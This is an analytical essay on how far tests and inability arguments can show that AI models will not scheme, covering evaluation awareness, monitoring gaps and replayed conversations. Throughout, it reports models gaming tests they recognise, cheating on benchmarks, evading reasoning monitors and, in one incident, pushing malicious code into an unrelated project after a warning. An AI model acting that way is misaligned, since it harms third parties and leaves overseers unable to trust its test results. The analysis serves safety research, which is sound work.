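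Dependence between episodes has the opposite effect. All copies of the agent share the same weights, so they may share a blind spot. Suppose there is a 50% chance that every copy can use the fact about the monitor and a 50% chance that none can, while the other four facts still vary from episode to episode as before. Our estimate for a single episode is still 1/32. But the chance that the agent can use all five facts together in at least one of 100 episodes falls from 96% to about 50%, because running more episodes doesn't help if every copy has the blind spot.

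Uneven self-knowledge also makes long plans harder, but how much harder depends on whether the agent can wait between steps. For example, a plan might take three episodes and require all five facts in each. If the three episodes must be consecutive, the chance that 100 independent episodes contain such a run is only about 0.3%. If they can come at any time, and the agent's earlier work survives until the next one, the chance is about 61%.

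Balesni and colleagues expect the threat from a schemer that is not very consistent to stay within particular deployments, where developers could deal with it more easily. In its report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) likewise argued that the evidence was strongly reassuring about harms that would require long, reliable work without detection, but less reassuring about other harms. An agent that only occasionally puts the facts together may never finish a month-long plan, but it could still do harm in a single episode.

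### What failed attempts reveal

An agent with uneven self-knowledge should also make mistakes that give it away. Suppose it acts on its aim whenever it remembers the other four facts, whether or not it remembers the monitor. Then it will have forgotten the monitor in half of its attempts. If the developer catches 80% of those attempts and none of the others, the chance of catching one before the agent makes an attempt while remembering the monitor is 0.8/(0.8 + 1), or about 44%.

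An early warning is more likely if the agent has more to remember. If it needs two separate facts about oversight, each available half the time, it will forget at least one in three quarters of its attempts, and the chance of an early warning rises to about 71%. That is much better than nothing, but it would be a poor safeguard if the first informed attempt could do irreversible damage.

Anthropic relies on a similar argument in its August 2026 report on the risks from its models. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarises part of it as the claim that, to succeed even once, a model would have to think about a harmful plan so often that the company would catch it. Mowshowitz is sceptical, partly because developers already detect and tolerate milder misbehaviour, and dangerous misbehaviour might not look very different.

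The cybersecurity incidents are another reason for doubt, because the transcripts had recorded what the models did. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but the search missed a set of transcripts. The company didn't find a fourth incident, from January, until August 2026. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

According to a letter to Anthropic from Rep. Casar's office in the US House of Representatives, the company began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. A developer has to look for reckless attempts to catch 80% of them, and in this case nobody looked for several months, although the evidence was there the whole time.

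### When ignorance makes a model reckless

An agent that knows it is being watched may wait for a better opportunity, but a false belief about its situation may lead it to go ahead at once. The letter from Casar's office quotes Anthropic's account of an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 was about to publish a malicious software package. The model correctly worked out that this would be a real attack if its environment were real, but it "nonetheless convinced itself that it was still in a simulation".

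Mythos 5 also made a serious mistake in the UK test of July 2026, when it mistook a real software project for part of its target. The project's maintainer had no connection with the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model kept trying to get harmful code into the project after an outside developer warned that the code was malicious. The attempt failed, and the run ended only when the model used up its token allowance. A competent schemer would presumably have stopped once somebody noticed, if only to avoid attracting more attention.

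Better self-knowledge could therefore make a model safer or more dangerous, depending on its goals. If Mythos 5 would have stopped on learning that the project was unrelated to the test, correcting its belief would have prevented the harm. But if its goal was to do harm and it only misjudged its chances, correcting its beliefs would have made it more careful about when to act.

These incidents also count against the claim that severe harm requires stealth. That claim assumes that ordinary oversight would catch open misbehavior in time. An agent that attacks a hospital's computers because it thinks they are simulated can do severe harm without stealth if nobody reads its transcript for months. None of the known incidents did harm on that scale, but their causes included a network misconfiguration and a model's mistaken belief, neither of which requires much skill at hiding.

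A safety case based on inability to scheme could still be sound if it claimed only that a model could not cause severe harm by scheming. The developer would then need a separate argument about harm from honest mistakes and convenient false beliefs.

### How long limited abilities can reassure

By 2026, Anthropic was relying on a different kind of inability. Its *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", meaning roughly the ability to evade Anthropic's oversight. According to Mowshowitz's description of the evidence, the models are bad at reasoning without writing it down, keeping things out of their chain of thought and disguising their actions. A model could lack these skills even if it knew everything about its situation.

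Anthropic acknowledges that if it is wrong about covert capabilities, many of its other claims fail too. It also says that these capabilities may be stronger than it believes, that they could change suddenly as models grow, and that evaluation awareness may be more common than it thinks. These limitations are connected because most of the evidence about covert capabilities comes from tests.

METR examined the report that October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment had been low as of July. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident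 that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but removed nothing. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This makes the "low risk" verdict more worrying than it sounds, because with weaker monitoring the argument depends more on what the models can't do.

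An argument that models are too limited to scheme has to be updated as models improve, and they are improving quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the length of task that models complete half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. They measured length by how long skilled people need for the task. The tasks mostly involve software, so this does not measure progress in scheming.

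The limits of models' capabilities are also getting harder to measure, and a developer whose tests are too easy can't tell how far a model is from being dangerous. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on the model's capabilities, although it thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic had become less confident in its assessment of a stronger internal model because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

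The conclusions of a safety case may not last long either. Phuong and colleagues intended theirs to cover the models they tested and those models' immediate successors. Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 also covered Opus 4.1, but the company said there that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not meet its conditions.

Self-knowledge may improve more slowly than other abilities. o3 did not get significantly better at telling tests from real use during the training that made it more capable. The same gap in self-knowledge could persist through several generations of models.

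But developers have commercial reasons to remove blind spots. A coding agent that doesn't know the date, can't find its own tools or mistakes a customer's request for a test is annoying to use. When developers try to fix such problems, they may give the model some of the facts it would need to scheme.

Small improvements could also have a large combined effect. If the agent in the five-fact example could use each fact 80% of the time instead of 50%, it could use all five together in about 33% of episodes instead of 3%. At 90%, it could do so in 59%. A developer who tested each fact separately would see steady progress and might not expect such a large change in how often the agent could combine them.

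A developer who wants to rely on a model's inability to scheme should therefore test each new model both as it normally runs and with the facts it lacks about itself supplied. If adding one sentence about its set-up lets the model succeed where it had failed, the developer should treat it as having the ability, unless they can reliably keep that information out of every prompt and file the model will read.

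## Whether good behaviour in tests carries over to deployment

If a developer cannot show that a model is unable to scheme, they have to argue that it would not scheme, and most of the evidence for that comes from tests. If the model behaves well in tests because it recognises them, the results may be weak evidence of how it will behave in deployment. But recognising a test does not always improve a model's behaviour, so test results can also make a model look worse than it is.

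### Misconduct as a weighted average

Suppose that in each episode a model takes its situation to be one of three things: a safety test, a puzzle or real work. Call this its reading of the situation. Let w(r, s) be the share of episodes in setting s, either testing or deployment, that get reading r. Let m(r) be the share of episodes with that reading in which the model misbehaves. Its overall rate of misconduct in the setting is then:

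M(s) = the sum, over all readings r, of w(r, s) × m(r)

The figures in this example are invented.

| Reading | Misconduct with this reading | Share of tests | Share of deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety test | 1% | 60% | 1% |
| Puzzle | 30% | 30% | 4% |
| Real work | 5% | 10% | 95% |

The model misbehaves in about 10% of test episodes (0.6 × 1% + 0.3 × 30% + 0.1 × 5%) and, by the same calculation, about 6% of deployment episodes. The tests overstate how often the model misbehaves in deployment because it often takes them for puzzles and behaves badly in puzzles, as Gemini seemed to.

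Now suppose the developer notices this and trains the model until it misbehaves in only 1% of the episodes it takes for puzzles. The rate in tests falls from 10% to 1.4%, but the rate in deployment falls only from 6% to 4.8%, because the model takes nearly all deployment episodes for real work and the training hasn't changed its behaviour in those. The rate in deployment is now more than three times the rate in tests.

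### Where the formula fails

The formula is true within one setting however researchers sort the episodes. It helps predict behaviour in deployment only if m(r) is the same in tests and deployment, which it may not be. Testers often put a temptation in every scenario, such as a password the model is not allowed to use, while most customers' tasks contain none. A model that misbehaves in 5% of the tests it mistakes for real work may misbehave much less often in actual work. To compare the two settings fairly, researchers need episodes with similar opportunities to misbehave.

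Sorting episodes by whether the model takes them for tests or real work also leaves out how sure the model is. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it thinks there is less than a 20% chance that it is being tested. It might put that chance at 30% in tests that it takes for real work and at 5% with ordinary customers. Researchers who sorted both kinds of episode under "real work" would see no misconduct in the tests and a lot in deployment.

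A model can also change its interpretation of the situation partway through an episode, as Gemini sometimes did, and then it is unclear which interpretation the episode should be classified under.

Finally, a reading may have no effect on behaviour. If a model makes backups out of habit, m(r) is the same for every reading, and tests predict its behaviour in deployment well even if it recognises all of them. Results are harder to interpret when something else, such as how harmful a request is, affects both the reading and the behaviour.

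Zhuang and Aranguri sorted runs of Qwen3-32B by what the model said about being tested. In about two thirds of the runs, it didn't mention a test. The average refusal rate across all groups, weighted by size, was about 44%, roughly nine percentage points higher than in the runs with no mention. If the remarks about tests caused the whole difference, Qwen would refuse that much less often in a setting where it never thought of tests.

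The refusal rate differed by 45 points between runs where Qwen mentioned only a safety test and runs where it mentioned no test. But some requests prompted far more mentions of tests than others, and the gap shrinks to 35 points when each request counts equally. The researchers had also picked the 55 requests that made Qwen mention tests most, so the effect on a typical benchmark should be smaller.

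### How far awareness inflates safety scores

Aranguri and Bloom measured the effect on a wider range of tests in *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety* (2026). According to *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, they ran open models on about 19 benchmarks and had another model flag runs where the reasoning considered whether the task was an evaluation. It flagged about 3–6% of runs, and in those the models refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often than in the rest.

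Those figures imply the inflation is small. Even if 6% of runs mention a test and the refusal rate in those runs is 18 points higher because of it, the overall refusal rate rises by only about one point. The effect could be much larger if models also refuse more when they recognise a test without mentioning it, which counting remarks cannot detect.

Zhuang and Aranguri report that, in the earlier study, Kimi K2.5 complied at different rates depending on whether its reasoning resumed just before or just after the remark. This suggests that the remark itself affected compliance, though the same method did not give a clear answer for Qwen.

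The rate of such remarks can also change quickly between versions of a model. It roughly doubled from Olmo 3 to Olmo 3.1, which differs only in having had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning. The follow-up study of Olmo ran 444 harmful prompts eight times each on versions from different stages of training. Remarks were rare after pretraining, common during supervised fine-tuning, rarer after a stage that trained the model to prefer some answers over others, and common again during reinforcement learning.

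Some of Olmo's remarks about being tested may be imitation. Its fine-tuning data included DeepSeek-R1's answers to 6,735 safety prompts, and 21% of those answers contained such remarks. Olmo may have learned to write "maybe they're testing me" as part of discussing a harmful request. To rule out the harmfulness of the request as an explanation, the researchers compared runs of the same prompt, and found that the effect of awareness on refusals varied a lot from one version to the next. Reinforcement learning seemed to increase the effect, but the results were noisy.

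A model might also score better on safety benchmarks because it learned in training how tests work, even if it never mentions being tested. Donnelly and colleagues cite *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer* (2026), by Deckenbach and colleagues, as evidence that this may happen. If it does, discarding the runs in which a model mentions a test would still leave its scores inflated.

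Donnelly and colleagues also describe *Decomposing and Measuring Evaluation Awareness* (Li and colleagues, 2026), which separates how recognisable a test is from how inclined a model is to change its behaviour when it recognises one. In the formula, recognisability affects w, and the model's inclination affects the differences between the values of m. A single "awareness" score can therefore rise because the tests became easier to recognise, even if the model is no more inclined to behave differently in them.

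### Models that do worse in tests

OpenAI has found that some of its tests understate how well models behave in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, restriction or obstacle and must decide how to respond. All six models made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable situations from real use.

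The gap was largest for the models that most often stated the wrong purpose for the test. Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the agents. Telling them only that this was an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling them the correct purpose or an incorrect one shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions.

This resembles the first version of the invented example, in which the model does badly because it mistakes many tests for puzzles. The staged decisions may also have been harder than the real ones, which would explain part of the gap. The experiment with stated purposes avoids that problem because the tasks stayed the same. But an agent that respects a restriction once it learns that the test is about restrictions may only be trying to pass, so the improvement is not evidence of good motives.

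Test results for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 may overstate how well it behaves in deployment. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to the start of a task built to tempt models into cheating: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

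The line mentions what the benchmark measures, so the result is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's finding that the word "evaluation" alone has little effect. The result may understate the effect of recognising the test. If Fable 5.2 already recognised the test in half of the runs without the line, and cheated in 7% of those, it must have cheated in 61% of the other half for the overall rate to be 34%.

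Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time across peralice's whole benchmark, a third as often as Claude Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. But it exploited flaws in an ordinary programming task, and peralice's impression was that it lies, overclaims and takes advantage of weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does. The work took only a few days and peralice calls it tentative, but this is a plausible case of a model improving mainly on the tests it can recognise.

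### What developers report

Developers now discuss evaluation awareness in most of their system cards, but an outside evaluator may be unable to do much about it. Apollo Research's decision not to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 was therefore reasonable. If the model recognises nearly all tests, running more of them will measure more precisely how it behaves when it recognises a test, but will not show how it behaves otherwise.

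Anthropic could go further because it had access to the model's activations. It suppressed several directions associated with evaluation awareness and repeated its audits. According to a passage from the system card, quoted in an online discussion started by Ivanov, suppressing one direction, called "Testing vs. Conversation", moderately increased misaligned behaviour and reduced remarks about being tested. The steered Opus 4.6 misbehaved more than unsteered Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, but less than unsteered Sonnet 4.5.

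In effect, this steering estimates how the model would behave if it believed the tests were real situations. Random directions had much smaller effects, so it is unlikely that just any disturbance of the activations would have done the same. But so did the other awareness directions, which means the estimate depends on one direction out of several. As with Sonnet 4.5, steering may also have made the model worse at noticing suspicious requests.

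For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported a different measure. An investigator model with tools for reading activations reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored how far an internal sense of being tested had shaped a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more out of 10, against 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

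The missing estimate makes a big difference. If Mythos 5.2 misbehaves in 2% of audits, and all of these are among the 57% with lower scores, the rate in that group is 3.5%. If the model would have misbehaved at the same rate in the other 43% without the awareness, the audits understate misconduct by 1.5 percentage points. The understatement could be far greater if the scenarios that arouse suspicion are also the most tempting. But if awareness leads the model to treat scenarios as games, the audits could instead overstate misconduct.

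OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, reported more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes it, the model was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. If so, a low rate of remarks about testing would be even less reassuring than usual.

Another approach is to make tests more realistic. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 new scenarios to its auditing tool, as well as measures to make simulated scenarios harder to recognise as tests. Anthropic has also preferred to use audits as case studies when the model did not mention an evaluation, but acknowledges that this is "far from enough" to rule out subtler awareness.

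### Replaying real conversations

If tests and deployment produced the same mixture of readings, the formula would give the same rate for both, and researchers would not need to know what the readings were. OpenAI tries to achieve roughly this by replaying real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations users had with an earlier model, stopped each one after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply.

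They compared these replays with real use and with traditional tests, using GPT-5.2. Separate copies of the model read each transcript and judged whether it came from a test, while monitors looked for awareness and metagaming in the original reasoning.

| Transcripts | Classified as a test when asked | Mentioned an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
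| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |

Copies of GPT-5.2 that judged whether transcripts came from tests or real use mistook only about one of about 10,000 scheming test runs for real use. If GPT-5.2 recognised the tests that reliably while it was working, those runs contain almost no evidence of how it behaves when it thinks the work is real. It may have recognised fewer, because the copies saw the whole transcript and were asked directly whether it was a test. The copies often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations they mistook for tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

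The replays predicted some kinds of misconduct well. When the rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by at least half between releases, the replays correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same was about as accurate overall as using the replays, because many rates barely changed.

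The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to fixable differences between the replay software and the real product.

Replaying is less suited to detecting scheming. A misdeed that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. The method also generates a single reply, so it would miss a plan that unfolds over many. And a new model may get opportunities that no earlier model had, so no old conversations would contain them.

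Agents are even harder to test realistically, because their work depends on files and services that change. In a separate experiment with records of OpenAI staff using its coding agent, another model simulated the tools. When the simulator had access to the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only services, a model trying to pick out the real transcript chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without that access, it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. A later model may still be able to recognise a replay that this one could not.

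### Good behaviour that depends on being watched

A model may believe its work is real and still behave well only because it expects someone to check. OpenAI's researchers worry about this case. Replaying conversations would measure such a model's behaviour correctly as long as the replays included the same clues about monitoring as real use.

OpenAI's study of metagaming also describes how the problem could get worse. When developers catch misconduct in deployment, they may turn it into a test and train later models to pass, but they can't do this for misconduct they miss. Over several rounds, this could unintentionally favour models that misbehave only where nobody is monitoring them.

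A model's general suspicion that it is being tested could be protective. The discussion of *A framework for eval awareness* includes an argument that a model's skill at recognising tests may be tolerable as long as it is bad at recognising deployment. Such a model could not safely wait until deployment to misbehave, because it would never be confident that it had been deployed. According to the same argument, none of this matters much for a model that reasons poorly about strategy, as many current models do.

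A model's confusion about whether it is being monitored could make its misbehaviour much easier to catch. Suppose a model works on a million episodes, 10,000 of them unmonitored, and misbehaves in 20% of the episodes it believes are unmonitored. If it identifies the unmonitored episodes perfectly, it misbehaves 2,000 times, all unseen. If it instead guesses at random which 10,000 are unmonitored, it still misbehaves 2,000 times, but about 1,980 of those are in monitored episodes, so the developer would very probably notice long before the end.

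That is a strong argument for keeping models uncertain, but it depends on what the model suspects. A model that suspects someone is testing its honesty may be careful, while one that suspects the company it works for is imaginary may be reckless, as Claude Mythos 5 was when it convinced itself that it was in a simulation. Suspicion also makes a model less useful, as when Gemini argues with users about the date. And the protection disappears if a later model learns to tell monitored work from unmonitored work.

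In *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, Cam (2026) proposes preserving some of this uncertainty by removing details of specific tests, training environments and monitoring from the pretraining data of potentially dangerous models. Cam admits that the argument relies heavily on intuition and that experiments are still under way. If Deckenbach and colleagues are right that models get safer scores when they know how tests work, filtering might also make the scores reflect models' real behaviour more accurately. But Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that a model that knows less about tests may more often misunderstand a test's purpose and do badly as a result.

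Developers could instead try to make the model's behaviour depend less on its beliefs about testing. Anthropic's constitution for Claude asks it to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested, and to act as though the consequences may be real. cheema calls this evaluation invariance. In the formula, it means that m(r) is the same for every reading, so it no longer matters whether the model suspects a test more often in testing than in deployment.

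A model can behave consistently and still be unsafe. On peralice's task, Fable 5.1 was far more consistent than Fable 5.2, but it cheated in more than half of its runs whether or not the prompt mentioned a benchmark. Fable 5.2 cheated less in both conditions, but its results depended so much on one added line that they are a poorer guide to what it will do elsewhere.
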